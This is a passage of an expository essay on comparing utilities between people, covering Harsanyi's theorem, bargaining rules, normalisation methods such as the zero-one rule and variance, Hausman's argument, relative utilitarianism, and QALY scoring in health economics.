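|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gift to Ann | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gift to Bob | 0 | 1 | 2 |
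| Picnic | 0.5 | 0.4 | ? |

Consider a gamble with a 50% chance of the gift to Ann, a 40% chance of the gift to Bob and a 10% chance of nothing. Its expected utility is 0.5 for Ann and 0.4 for Bob, so both are indifferent between it and the picnic, and the planner must be too. The planner's expected utility for the gamble is 0.5 · 3 + 0.4 · 2 = 2.3, so her utility for the picnic must also be 2.3, which is 3 times Ann's plus 2 times Bob's.

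The general proof uses the same idea. If each person's expected utility is the same in two gambles, the gambles must have the same W, so W depends only on the list of individual utilities. Tossing a coin between two gambles gives each person the average of her two expected utilities. Because the planner also ranks gambles by expected utility, the W of the coin toss is the average of the two gambles' values of W. The same holds for mixtures in any other proportions, with weighted averages. A function that preserves all these averages must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

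Harsanyi's planner needs a ranking only for the preferences that people actually have. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out such a ranking, because its conditions connect the rankings for different possible sets of preferences.

In the example, Ann's weight is 3 and Bob's is 2. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 10, her utility for the picnic becomes 5. The planner's preferences are the same as before, so the formula must still give 2.3, and it does if Ann's weight falls to 0.3:

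0.3 · 5 + 2 · 0.4 = 2.3.

Rescaling the utilities changes the weights 3 and 2, but the planner still values Ann getting her gift and Bob getting his in the ratio 3 to 2. The weights therefore don't show that Ann counts for more or has stronger preferences. The theorem guarantees that a consistent planner has some such ratio, but it doesn't determine which.

In the choice between A and B, a planner who adds up utilities measured in sandwiches picks A, because Ann's gain of 2 exceeds Bob's loss of 1. A planner who adds up utilities measured in holidays picks B, because Bob's loss of 0.3 exceeds Ann's gain of 0.1. On the original scales, the first planner weights Ann and Bob in the ratio 3 to 1, and the second weights them 1 to 2. Both planners satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions.

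Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes Jeremy Bentham, himself a utilitarian, conceding that adding one man's happiness to another's is like adding 20 apples to 20 pears. A grocer can add apples to pears once they have prices, and Harsanyi's weights are like prices. Utilitarians usually want the weights to be equal, but equal weights are meaningless until the utilities have a common unit. Blackorby and colleagues derive an unweighted sum in their version of the theorem, using an anonymity condition under which swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. But swapping Ann's utility of 5 with Bob's utility of 3 is a fair test of impartiality only if a 5 means the same for both.

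A weight can also combine how the two scales compare with how much the planner cares about each person, and the theorem doesn't separate these. If Ann's weight is three times Bob's, the planner may think that a unit on Ann's scale represents three times as much as a unit on Bob's, or she may think the units are equal and care three times as much about Ann. Her choices would be the same in either case.

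### Bargaining without a common unit

Some rules do without a common unit by starting from what happens if people fail to agree. John Nash proposed one in 1950. If Ann and Bob's utilities in that event are d₁ and d₂, his rule selects the outcome with the largest product of gains,

(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂).

Multiplying Ann's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Adding a constant to her utilities changes u₁ and d₁ by the same amount, so u₁ − d₁ stays the same.

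Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule in 1975. It selects the efficient outcome at which both people get the same fraction of their largest possible gains. A person's largest possible gain is the most she could gain without leaving the other worse off than if they failed to agree. Rescaling Ann's utilities multiplies her gain and her largest possible gain by the same number, so the fraction doesn't change.

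Suppose Ann and Bob have 100 hours of studio time to divide. Each person's VNM utility rises steadily with the hours they get, but Bob has no use for more than 50. The table shows the division under each rule, with Ann's hours first.

| If they fail to agree | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gets any time | 50, 50 | 66.7, 33.3 |
| Ann gets 40 hours, Bob none | 70, 30 | 72.7, 27.3 |
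| Bob gets 40 hours, Ann none | 50, 50 | 51.4, 48.6 |

When neither has a fallback, Ann could gain up to 100 hours and Bob up to 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her twice as much as him. If Ann has a fallback of 40 hours, her share under the Nash rule rises from 50 to 70 hours, although neither person's preferences have changed. This makes sense for negotiators, because someone who can walk away with 40 hours won't settle for less. It is harder to justify when a planner makes the decision. The planner would have to invent what would happen if Ann and Bob failed to agree, and both rules would then favour whoever has the better fallback, who may have it only because they are more powerful.

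Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, counts these two rules among the ways to reach a decision while rejecting interpersonal comparisons altogether. But he notes that other bargaining rules require such comparisons and have properties that may be quite desirable in some situations.

In *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, written for a colloquium in 1967, Lloyd Shapley treats the comparability of utilities as a concept derived from bargaining. He considers an outcome acceptable only if we can rescale the utilities so that the outcome is both equitable and efficient. Under the Nash rule, for example, we can divide each person's utilities by her gain at the selected outcome. The two gains are then equal, and no other outcome has a larger total.

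In the studio example, this makes an hour of Ann's worth the same as an hour of Bob's when neither has a fallback. When Bob has a fallback of 40 hours, Ann gains 50 hours and Bob only 10, so each of his hours counts as much as five of hers. Having somewhere else to get studio time doesn't make Bob want it five times as badly, which is a problem for Shapley's view that bargaining tests how badly people want things. The rates describe the terms of an agreement, and strength of preference is at most one influence on those terms.

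### Comparing preferences and comparing welfare

Perhaps people's welfare could provide the missing unit. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, lists several things we might be comparing, including momentary happiness, long-term satisfaction with life, and some more objective standard by which a happy slave is worse off than a self-pitying millionaire. We might also compare the preferences people state, the ones they act on, or the ones they would have if they knew everything.

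Comparing the strength of two people's preferences can give a different result from comparing their welfare, since people may care a great deal about things that hardly affect their own lives. If Ann wants to save a distant forest and Bob wants a cure for his migraines, Bob may have more welfare at stake even though Ann has the stronger preference. So even if we could measure both people's welfare in the same unit, we could use that unit for their preferences only if each person's utility depended on their own welfare alone.

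Still, people seem able to compare welfare in everyday life. Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* begins with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Pivato contrasts Zara, who is healthy, comfortable and safe, with Juan, who is in a concentration camp. Hardly anyone would deny that Zara is better off. Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Pivato's example compares levels of welfare, while Sen's compares a gain with losses, as adding up utilities requires.

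A rough exchange rate between two people's units can be enough for a decision. Suppose we know only that one of Ann's units is worth between 0.5 and 3 of Bob's. We couldn't settle the choice between A and B, because Ann's gain of 2 would be worth anywhere from 1 to 6 of Bob's units, and his loss is 3. But if Bob's loss were only 0.5, Ann's gain would outweigh it at every rate in the range. Pivato thinks many policy questions are this easy, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. Robbins would say, though, that the range itself comes from our conventions.

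Pivato also points out that people compare themselves with their past and future selves, whose personalities may be quite different. A person can remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager than she does now. If we can make comparisons across such changes, he argues, we can plausibly make at least some between different people. The analogy is encouraging, but the pianist relies on her memory of being a teenager, and nobody has memories of being two different people.

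Harsanyi's answer was that we can imagine it. As Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, explains, Harsanyi's observer puts herself in other people's places and takes over their preferences completely. She then has preferences between positions in society, such as being Ann with A or being Bob with B. If these satisfy the VNM axioms, she has a single utility function U for all the positions. With an even chance of being either person, she prefers A to B exactly when

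U(Ann, A) − U(Ann, B) > U(Bob, B) − U(Bob, A).

The comparison between two people is now a comparison between two differences on the observer's scale. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance requires the observer to respect Ann's preferences when she imagines being Ann, and Bob's when she imagines being Bob. So the left side of the inequality is some positive number times Ann's gap of 2, and the right side is some positive number times Bob's gap of 3.

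Harsanyi called such numbers conversion ratios. The observer favours A if Ann's number is more than 1.5 times Bob's. Two observers can both respect everything Ann and Bob prefer and still choose different numbers. If the observer no longer has any preferences of her own, it isn't clear what she could base her choice on.

Gandjour reports a related objection to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought that we already compare people's mental states whenever we interpret their behaviour. Ruth Weintraub replied that this only forces us to give everyone's utilities the same range, which doesn't show that their preferences are equally intense. Gandjour thinks the same criticism applies to Harsanyi's conversion ratios, and cites Weymark in support.

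Matthew Adler objects that the observer may have the wrong kind of preference. In a society with incomes from $20,000 to $100,000, a strictly impartial observer might not care whether she was the poorest person or the richest, since the distribution is the same either way, but the poorest person is surely worse off. Adler also doubts that someone born in 1980 can imagine having been born in the first century BC while remaining herself. He would replace empathy with sympathy, so the observer would ask which outcome she would want for Ann if she cared about Ann without reservation. Gandjour argues that sympathy gives only an ordinal comparison, which isn't enough to weigh Ann's gain against Bob's loss.

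Harsanyi also relied on a similarity postulate, which is that once we have allowed for differences in taste, upbringing and so on, we should assume that people's basic reactions are much the same. He defended this as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. It gives us a reply to the man from the superior caste who claims tenfold satisfaction. We can't prove him wrong, but he has a body and nervous system like anyone else's, and the hypothesis that he feels ten times as much explains nothing about him that we couldn't explain without it. Robbins demanded a direct test, but scientists accept plenty of claims that they can't test so directly.

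The postulate is more convincing for pain and pleasure than for preferences in general. People's bodies respond to burns and hunger in similar ways, so we can reasonably infer that similar burns hurt them about equally. When Ann wants to save a forest and Bob wants to preserve a cathedral, they may have no common reaction that would let us compare the strength of their preferences.

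## Scaling each agent by the range or spread of its own utilities

Even if nothing affects Ann and Bob equally, we can define a unit for each person from that person's own utilities. The best-known way is the zero-one rule, which gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best outcome a utility of 1. If saving the forest takes Ann a tenth of the way from her worst outcome to her best, and saving the cathedral takes Bob a fifth of the way from his worst to his best, Bob's preference counts twice as much as Ann's.

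Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call rules like this statistical normalisation methods, because they treat some statistic of the utilities, here the range, as equal for everyone. Someone might use such a rule because she believes the distance from worst to best really is the same for everyone. Or she might believe that it differs, but that letting people with extreme preferences settle every decision would be unfair. Or she might think there is no fact about how people's utilities compare, but that people still need some way to reach an agreement. An argument for one of these positions may not support the others.

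Except where Hausman's argument turns to welfare, strength of preference here means the trade-offs each agent accepts in gambles.

### Six rules and one choice

To apply the rules we need a list of options and a weight m(x) for each option x, with the weights adding up to 1. Let ū be the weighted average of an agent's utilities. Each rule divides her utilities by a measure of spread, s:

- Range (the zero-one rule): s = max u − min u
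- Max-mean: s = max u − ū
- Mean-min: s = ū − min u
- Variance: s = √(Σ m(x) · (u(x) − ū)²), the standard deviation
- Mean absolute difference: s = Σ m(x) · m(y) · |u(x) − u(y)|, summed over all pairs of options
- Median deviation: s = Σ m(x) · |u(x) − median of u|

We can also shift each agent's utilities up or down. This adds the same amount to every option's total, so it doesn't change any decision. If an agent is indifferent between all the options, the range or spread of her utilities, s, is 0, and we leave her utilities as they are.

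Amartya Sen mentioned a version of mean-min in 1970, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested max-mean in 2013. Both wanted to show that the zero-one rule has rivals that look just as fair, and neither was recommending his own rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added the last three.

Suppose there are four equally weighted options, a, b, c and d. The first agent's utilities are (1, 0, 0, 0), so she wants a and doesn't care which of the others she gets. The second agent's are (0, 1, 1, 0).

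| Rule | s, first agent | s, second agent | First agent's scaled utility for a | Second agent's for b and c | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | a, b and c tie |
| Max-mean | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | b and c |
| Mean-min | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | a |
| Variance | 0.433 | 0.5 | 2.31 | 2 | a |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.375 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2 | a |
| Median deviation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | a |

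The rules disagree because the first agent likes a quarter of the options and the second likes half. If an agent sorts the options into good and bad, and the good ones have total weight p, the gap between good and bad after scaling is 1 under the zero-one rule, 1/p under mean-min, 1/(1 − p) under max-mean and 1/√(p(1 − p)) under variance normalisation. So under mean-min and variance normalisation, the options an agent likes each count for more if the agent likes only a few.

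The formulas also show a fault in two of the rules, mean-min and max-mean. Suppose one agent wants only a single option out of a hundred, and another wants only to avoid a single option out of a hundred. Their preferences are mirror images, so it is hard to see why either should count for more. But under mean-min the first agent's gap is 100 and the second's is about 1.01, and under max-mean these values are swapped. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both rules for this reason. The other four rules treat the two agents alike.

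### Hausman's argument for the zero-one rule

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility merely represents preference, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare people's utilities, and that the rule is morally unacceptable. Grilo (2026) posted a summary of Hausman's paper, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, under the same title. A language model wrote the summary, and Hausman called it accurate.

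Hausman criticizes the theory that a person is well off to the extent that the world is as she prefers it to be. On this theory, Jill is better off than Ira if she is higher in her preference ranking than he is in his. With rankings alone, we can make this comparison only at the top and the bottom. We can't compare places in the middle by counting the options above and below them, because any way of counting options is arbitrary, and once we include gambles there are infinitely many on either side.

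VNM utilities add distances between options to a preference ranking, but these distances help compare Jill's preferences with Ira's only if the utilities are bounded. Otherwise the distance above and below every option is infinite for both of them. If the utilities are bounded, Hausman argues, the two ends of the scale must match. When Jill and Ira are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any of what they prefer. Someone who says that Jill's bottom is lower than Ira's, or that their tops differ, must have in mind some measure of welfare besides preference, such as how miserable or happy each feels.

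Hausman supports this by imagining a change in Jill's preferences. Suppose Jill and Ira are each at the top of their own rankings, but Jill is worse off than Ira. Her preferences then change to match Ira's exactly, and she is at the top of her new ranking too. Judged by her own preferences, she is as well off as before, since she had everything she wanted and still does. But she is now just like Ira, so she must also be better off than before. To avoid the contradiction, Hausman concludes that people at the top of their rankings are equally well off.

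Hausman agrees with most of the complaints that the rule is unfair and, unlike its earlier defenders, doesn't appeal to fairness. Peter Hammond compared an undemanding person with a greedy one. If the first wants at most 10 loaves and the second 1,000, and each person's utility rises steadily up to that limit, then bringing both to 90% of their maximum takes 9 loaves for the undemanding person and 900 for the greedy one. A planner who instead adds up the scaled utilities favors the undemanding person, because a loaf adds 0.1 to that person's utility and 0.001 to the greedy person's. John Rawls objected that such a planner could do a great deal of good just by teaching people to have modest desires. Grilo's own objection is that taking a bacterium from its worst state to its best would count as much as doing the same for a human, though this assumes that bacteria have preferences.

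Hausman replies that all of these are objections to the theory of welfare. If we feel that two people with everything they want may still not be equally well off, we don't really believe that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. He answers an objection about thermometers in the same way. At 20 °C, ethanol is about 70% of the way from its freezing point to its boiling point, and water is 20% of the way. Chemists who measured heat by that fraction would have to call the ethanol hotter. On Hausman's view, they would be applying their concept of heat correctly but should replace it with a better one.

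Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply in a footnote that the zero-one rule is clearly not the only way to compare strengths of preference, and the rest of their paper describes others. This refutes Hausman if he meant that no other rule can produce a common unit from VNM utilities. But he had already objected that Sen's version of mean-min doesn't measure how fully anyone's preferences are satisfied, and he could say the same about variance normalisation. Variance normalisation also needs weights for the options, which aren't part of anyone's preferences.

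Hausman's argument has a more serious gap. Even if we accept that 0 means no satisfaction and 1 means complete satisfaction, this doesn't determine how much satisfaction the values in between represent. Squaring everyone's utilities, for example, leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but changes every value between them. To compare gains and losses in that range, Hausman must assume that satisfaction rises in proportion to VNM utility, an assumption Sen and Weymark refused to grant Harsanyi.

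Weintraub (1996), in a note also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, likewise holds that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She adds that if we must reject every conception of well-being that doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, we may have to reject other plausible conceptions too.

### The axioms behind relative utilitarianism

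Relative utilitarianism applies the zero-one rule to each person's utilities and then ranks options by the sum. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, prove that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main change is to Arrow's third condition, under which the ranking of options x and y depends only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens remove the part that prevents a planner from responding to how strong people's preferences are.

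A planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions uses a weighted sum of people's utilities, but she may change the weights whenever anyone's preferences change. The further axioms prevent this. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives a simplified version that makes it easier to see what each axiom does.

The argument begins with the rate at which the planner trades one person's chances against another's. Suppose she can move a small amount of probability from Bob's worst outcome to his best, but only by moving some probability from Ann's best outcome to her worst, and nobody else is affected. On the zero-one scale, the most she would move for Ann, for each unit of probability moved for Bob, is Bob's weight divided by Ann's.

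1. Separability. The rate between Ann and Bob depends only on their own preferences. It follows that each person's weight depends only on that person's preferences, so the planner can't give Ann extra weight because her tastes are unusual.
2. Invariance. Call an outcome redundant if each person considers it exactly as good as some gamble on the other outcomes. The rates stay the same if people change their minds only about which gambles the redundant outcomes are as good as. With enough outcomes, a series of such changes can turn any of the preferences in the theorem into any other, so a person's weight can't depend on her preferences at all. This rules out a paternalistic planner who gives less weight to people with bad taste.
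3. Anonymity. The planner treats everyone symmetrically. The fixed weights must then be equal.

Börgers and Choo's result requires at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people. It also excludes some combinations of preferences. It is an open question whether a natural set of axioms covers every combination.

Dhillon and Mertens use similar invariance and anonymity axioms, but replace separability with a continuity axiom and a very weak monotonicity axiom, which links the direction of the planner's preferences to that of individuals' preferences. Without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others have exactly the same preferences. The planner might count a hundred people with identical preferences as ten, but give full weight to anyone whose preferences differed slightly from theirs.

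The continuity axiom has to be intricate because relative utilitarianism isn't continuous in the simplest sense. Börgers and Choo give an example with three outcomes, where one person has utilities (1, 0.5 + e, 0) and another has (0, 0.5 − 0.5e, 1). The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5e and 1, so the planner prefers the middle outcome for any positive e, however small. At e = 0, she is indifferent between all three.

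Of these axioms, invariance most favours the zero-one rule over its rivals. Suppose Ann comes to like ten middling outcomes much more, while her best and worst outcomes stay the same. This would change the variance of her utilities, and therefore her weight under variance normalisation. Under invariance, her weight must stay the same if those outcomes are redundant. Anyone who thinks a person's weight should depend on how they value the middling outcomes will reject the axiom, so they are unlikely to find the theorem persuasive.

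Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule without considering how the weights change when preferences do. They measure the strength of a person's preference by how large a change in her chance of getting her best outcome rather than her worst would matter equally to her. Under their impartiality axiom, the planner should be indifferent when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength by this measure and nobody else has a preference. This assumes that the zero-one scale is the right one for comparing people, which Karni and Weymark acknowledge is a normative judgement. The scale treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't.

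### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a different standard, the principle of equal say. They mainly consider a person who isn't sure which moral theory is true and wants to weigh the theories by how confident she is in each. The theories take the place of agents, and a theory's utilities represent the strength of the reasons for each option. If she is equally confident in two theories, they should have equal influence over what she does.

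One objection to giving every agent equal influence is that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and some theories may imply that more is at stake. The principle is more attractive when the agents are people. But we want a voting system to give people equal influence, and someone who believes that Ann cares more than Bob about nearly everything has no reason to think that giving them equal influence reflects how strong their preferences are.

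They use the principle against the zero-one rule in the case of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. On the second theory, the choice between lying and telling the truth covers the whole scale from worst to best. Saving her family of four covers about 4/20,000,000,000 of the utilitarian scale. The case against lying therefore has a weight of 0.01, and the case for it about 0.0000000002. Under the zero-one rule, Sophie must tell the truth, and would have to even if she had only 0.000001% confidence in the absolutist theory.

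Variance normalisation is supposed to do better, because most options affect far fewer than ten billion people and the utilitarian theory's standard deviation is much smaller than its range. But the improvement may not be enough to change the decision. The absolutist theory sorts options into two classes, so the gap between them is at least two standard deviations. Sophie should therefore lie only if 0.99 · 4/s is greater than 0.01 · 2, which requires the utilitarian standard deviation s to be below about 200 lives. If options at the two ends of the scale have a combined weight of just one in a trillion, they alone raise s to about 10,000 lives. Median deviation is much less sensitive to these options because it doesn't square the distances, and they add only about a hundredth of a life to it.

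Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' main case for variance consists of two formal arguments. In the first, they treat a list of utilities as a point in space, with one dimension for each option. An agent who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the decision, so they measure an agent's say by the distance from her point to the nearest point that gives every option the same utility. For the first agent in the four-option example, (1, 0, 0, 0), the nearest such point is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), at a distance of

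√((3/4)² + 3 · (1/4)²) ≈ 0.87.

For the second agent, the nearest point is (½, ½, ½, ½), at a distance of 1. This distance is always proportional to the standard deviation. We multiply the first agent's utilities by about 1.15 to give the two agents equal say, and *a* then has the highest total.

This calculation uses straight-line distance. If we add up the differences along each dimension instead, equal say leads to median deviation, and if we take only the largest difference, it leads to the zero-one rule. Straight-line distance is the only one of the three that treats all directions alike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that this doesn't show it is the right one. The argument does rule out max-mean and mean-min.

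The second argument is based on voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election when we know nothing about the other votes. Suppose we give Ann's utilities u a small extra weight, e. This changes the group's choice from y to x only if y was ahead by less than about e · (u(x) − u(y)). For small e, the chance of such a narrow lead is proportional to u(x) − u(y). Averaged over all pairs of options, Ann's chance of changing the decision is proportional to the mean absolute difference of her utilities. So if equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, we should scale everyone's utilities to have the same mean absolute difference.

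However, Ann cares more about changing some decisions than others. If we multiply each chance by what she gains from the change, which is again u(x) − u(y), we get the average squared difference between two options. This is twice the variance, so giving everyone the same expected gain from extra weight leads to variance normalisation. The proof assumes that we have no prior information favouring any option, and that the chance of an option turning up in a decision doesn't depend on which others do.

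Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it more natural to include the gains, and conclude that variance normalisation is the best rule because it is the only one that both arguments support. But gains, unlike probabilities, can be compared between Ann and Bob only once we have chosen a common scale. They deal with this by requiring the gains to be measured on the same scale that is used to make the decision. That makes the method consistent, but it gives someone who doubts that the gains are comparable no reason to prefer variance to the mean absolute difference.

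### Scaling within a single decision

We could apply any of these rules to the options in a single decision, or to all the options that might ever come up. The first is easier, but it can lead to cycles. The following case simplifies one from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When a decision has only two options, every rule makes the gap between them the same for everyone who has a preference, so adding the scaled utilities amounts to a majority vote. Ann and Cleo prefer B to A, Ann and Bob prefer C to B, and Bob and Cleo prefer A to C, so the group's pairwise choices form a cycle. If we scale once over all three options, each option has the same total and there is no cycle.

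Scaling within each decision also hides that some decisions matter more to one person than to another. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give an example with five children in a kindergarten. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we scale over x and y alone, x wins by 4 to 1, because one extra toy counts as much as a life. If we also include possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies instead, one extra toy may be worth 0.001 to each of the four, while the cure is worth nearly 1 to the fifth, so y wins easily.

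Peitler and Schlag derive both versions from axioms. A planner who obeys the VNM axioms, follows unanimous preferences and treats people symmetrically can't both ignore people's preferences about unavailable options and keep the same ranking when the available options change. If she still ignores those preferences but lets the ranking change when she loses an option that isn't redundant, she must apply the zero-one rule to the available options. If she instead keeps the ranking fixed and relaxes the other requirement in a similar way, she must apply the rule to all possible options. Peitler and Schlag think either version may be reasonable, depending on the setting. The kindergarten example seems to count strongly against the first version, at least when lives are at stake.

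Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to scale across all decisions, but admit that this is much harder in practice. To know how strongly Ann prefers one dinner to another, we would need at least a rough idea of how the difference in utility between the dinners compares with the spread of her utilities over everything she might choose between. They say that they are describing which decisions are correct, and that people may need a simpler procedure for making decisions.

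### Which options to list and how to weight them

When we scale over a wide set of options, the result depends on which options are in the set. The zero-one rule is sensitive to the extremes, even when nobody would choose them. In the four-option example, it left a, b and c tied. Suppose we add an option e that has a utility of 0 for the first agent and −1 for the second. Neither agent prefers e to any other option, but adding it doubles the second agent's range and halves her scaled preference for b over a, so a now wins. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow observed this sensitivity in 1951.

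The other rules also depend on how many options of each kind there are. Suppose we list a twice, perhaps because it could take place in either of two identical rooms. Each agent now likes two of the five options, so a, b and c tie under all six rules. If we list a three times, b and c win under variance, mean-min, mean absolute difference and median deviation, all of which favoured a before. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong essay presenting joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, points out that only the zero-one rule is unaffected by copies.

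We can fix this by making the copies share a single weight, but then somebody has to choose the weights. Giving option a a weight of 1/2 and the other three options 1/6 each has the same effect as listing a three times. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's prior probabilities, those she would assign to the options before seeing any evidence. If she used her current probabilities, the exchange rate between two agents' utilities would change every time she learned something about her options. When the agents are people with different priors, everyone must use one fixed set of probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a group that wants to maximise an expected sum of utilities needs shared probabilities anyway. But here the probabilities also determine whose preferences count for more, so Ann and Bob have a new reason to disagree about them.

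*Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises another problem for variance. Its rules apply to the expected utilities of whole plans, which specify what to do in each situation. Suppose there is an even chance of rain, and the planner has two options if it rains and two if it stays dry. Ann cares only about the choice made if it rains, and Bob only about the choice made if it stays dry. Each gains 1 if the planner picks the option they prefer. Each of the four possible plans gives Ann an expected utility of 0 or 0.5, and the same is true for Bob, so both have a standard deviation of 0.25.

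Suppose that in dry weather a distant star looks either slightly redder or slightly bluer than usual, with equal probability, and the planner can make a different choice in each case. Bob doesn't care about the star, but some plans now give him his way under only one colour, so his expected utility can also be 0.25. His standard deviation falls to about 0.18, and his preferences count about 1.4 times as much as Ann's. His range is still 0.5, so nothing changes under the zero-one rule. The essay calls this a big worry for variance normalisation because the world is full of such irrelevant details.

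The version that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues published in 2020 avoids this problem. They calculate the variance within each situation, then average it over the situations, weighted by probability. Splitting dry weather into two equally good halves doesn't change that average.

Unbounded utilities cause trouble for every rule, though not always to the same extent. Imagine someone who, for any number N, is indifferent between one kitten for sure and a 1/N chance of N kittens. Her utility rises steadily with the number of kittens and has no maximum, so the zero-one rule and max-mean can't apply to her. Under the other rules, whether the spread of her utilities is finite depends on the weights given to the outcomes. If one kitten has weight 1/2, two kittens 1/4, three 1/8 and so on, the standard deviation is about 1.4 kittens. If the weights fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/n³, the variance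 is infinite but the mean absolute difference is finite. Dividing by an infinite spread would leave her with no influence, so whether she has any could depend on how quickly the weights fall for absurdly large numbers of kittens.

### A preference about the number of stars

Suppose that, for both Ann and Bob, the best and worst outcomes of ordinary decisions differ by 1 unit of utility. Ann also wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd, and this is worth 9 units to her, but nobody can change the number of stars.

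In everyday life, the zero-one rule makes Bob rather than Ann look like what Robert Nozick called a utility monster, someone whose gains are so large that a utilitarian must give them everything. Ann's range is 1 + 9 = 10, so after scaling, the stars are worth 0.9 to her and her everyday stakes shrink from 1 to 0.1. Bob's everyday stakes are still 1. If they both want the last concert ticket, and it is worth half of each person's everyday range, the ticket adds 0.05 to Ann's utility and 0.5 to Bob's. Bob gets it, and would get it even if he wanted it only a fifth as much.

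Variance normalisation has almost the same effect. Suppose half of the options are good for each person's everyday life and, independently, half have an odd number of stars. Bob's standard deviation is then 0.5, and Ann's is √(0.25 + 20.25) ≈ 4.5, so her everyday preferences count for about a ninth as much as his.

We can avoid this result by scaling the expected utilities of plans, as *Intertheoretic utility comparison* does. If there is an even chance that the number of stars is odd, the stars add 4.5 to Ann's expected utility under every plan. The range of her expected utilities is then 1, the same as Bob's, so their preferences for the ticket get equal weight.

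But if someone invents a way to count the stars and destroy one, the planner can make their number odd or even. Ann's range then jumps to 10, and her everyday preferences get a tenth of their former weight, although what she wants hasn't changed. In return she gets her way about the stars, which matter more to her than everything else put together, while Bob gets his way about concert tickets, so the change is less unfair than it sounds. If the same scaling had been used when nobody could affect the stars, she would have lost the tickets and got nothing in return.

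Hausman can't limit the scale to outcomes people can affect, because his scale must cover everything a person has a preference about, including outcomes no one can bring about. He accepts that, on his scale, people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off and people who are good at imagining misery come out better off. Limiting the scale would avoid that consequence, but it would also remove his reason for using the zero-one rule, because the top of the scale would no longer mean that someone has everything she wants.

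## Scaling all agents by the same outcomes or the same good

Under the zero-one rule, Ann's interest in the stars could lose her a concert ticket, because her scale ran from her own worst outcome to her own best. We could instead set everyone's scale by the same two outcomes. In 1953 the economist Clifford Hildreth proposed choosing outcomes X and Y such that everyone prefers X to Y, then assigning one utility to X and a lower one to Y, with both values the same for everyone, as Bleichrodt recounts in *Health utility indices and equity considerations* (1997). Health economists do this with full health as X and death as Y. For most of this section, strength of preference means the trade-offs each person accepts in gambles.

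### Death at 0 and full health at 1

A health service with a limited budget has to compare treatments that lengthen people's lives with treatments that improve them. A common method is to count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, a year with a condition scored at 0.6 counts as 0.6, and being dead counts as 0.

The standard gamble is one way to find a condition's score. Suppose we ask Ann and Bob to imagine living with severe back pain, and offer them a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills them. Ann is indifferent when p is 0.9, so she would accept a 10% risk of death. Bob is indifferent when p is 0.6. Since death is 0 and full health is 1, back pain scores 0.9 for Ann and 0.6 for Bob. The average is 0.75, so a cure is worth 0.25 QALYs a year.

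Each score is a difference ratio, with the step from death to full health as the unit. Averaging the two scores assumes that this step is as large for Ann as for Bob. If it were four times as large for Ann, a cure would be worth 4 · 0.1 = 0.4 to her in Bob's units, the same as it is worth to him, and the average score would be (4 · 0.9 + 0.6)/5 = 0.84. Jakubczyk (2022), in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, points out that a person may accept only a small risk of death either because the condition doesn't bother her much or because she is very afraid of dying. She gives the same answer to the gamble in both cases.

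Kenneth Arrow objected to any such use of VNM utilities because it would let people's taste for gambling determine who gets what. Bleichrodt considers two replies. The first is that medical decisions usually involve risk anyway. The second, which he adopts, is that VNM utilities are also meaningful when there is no risk. Neither reply gives a reason to think that Ann and Bob would lose equally much by dying.

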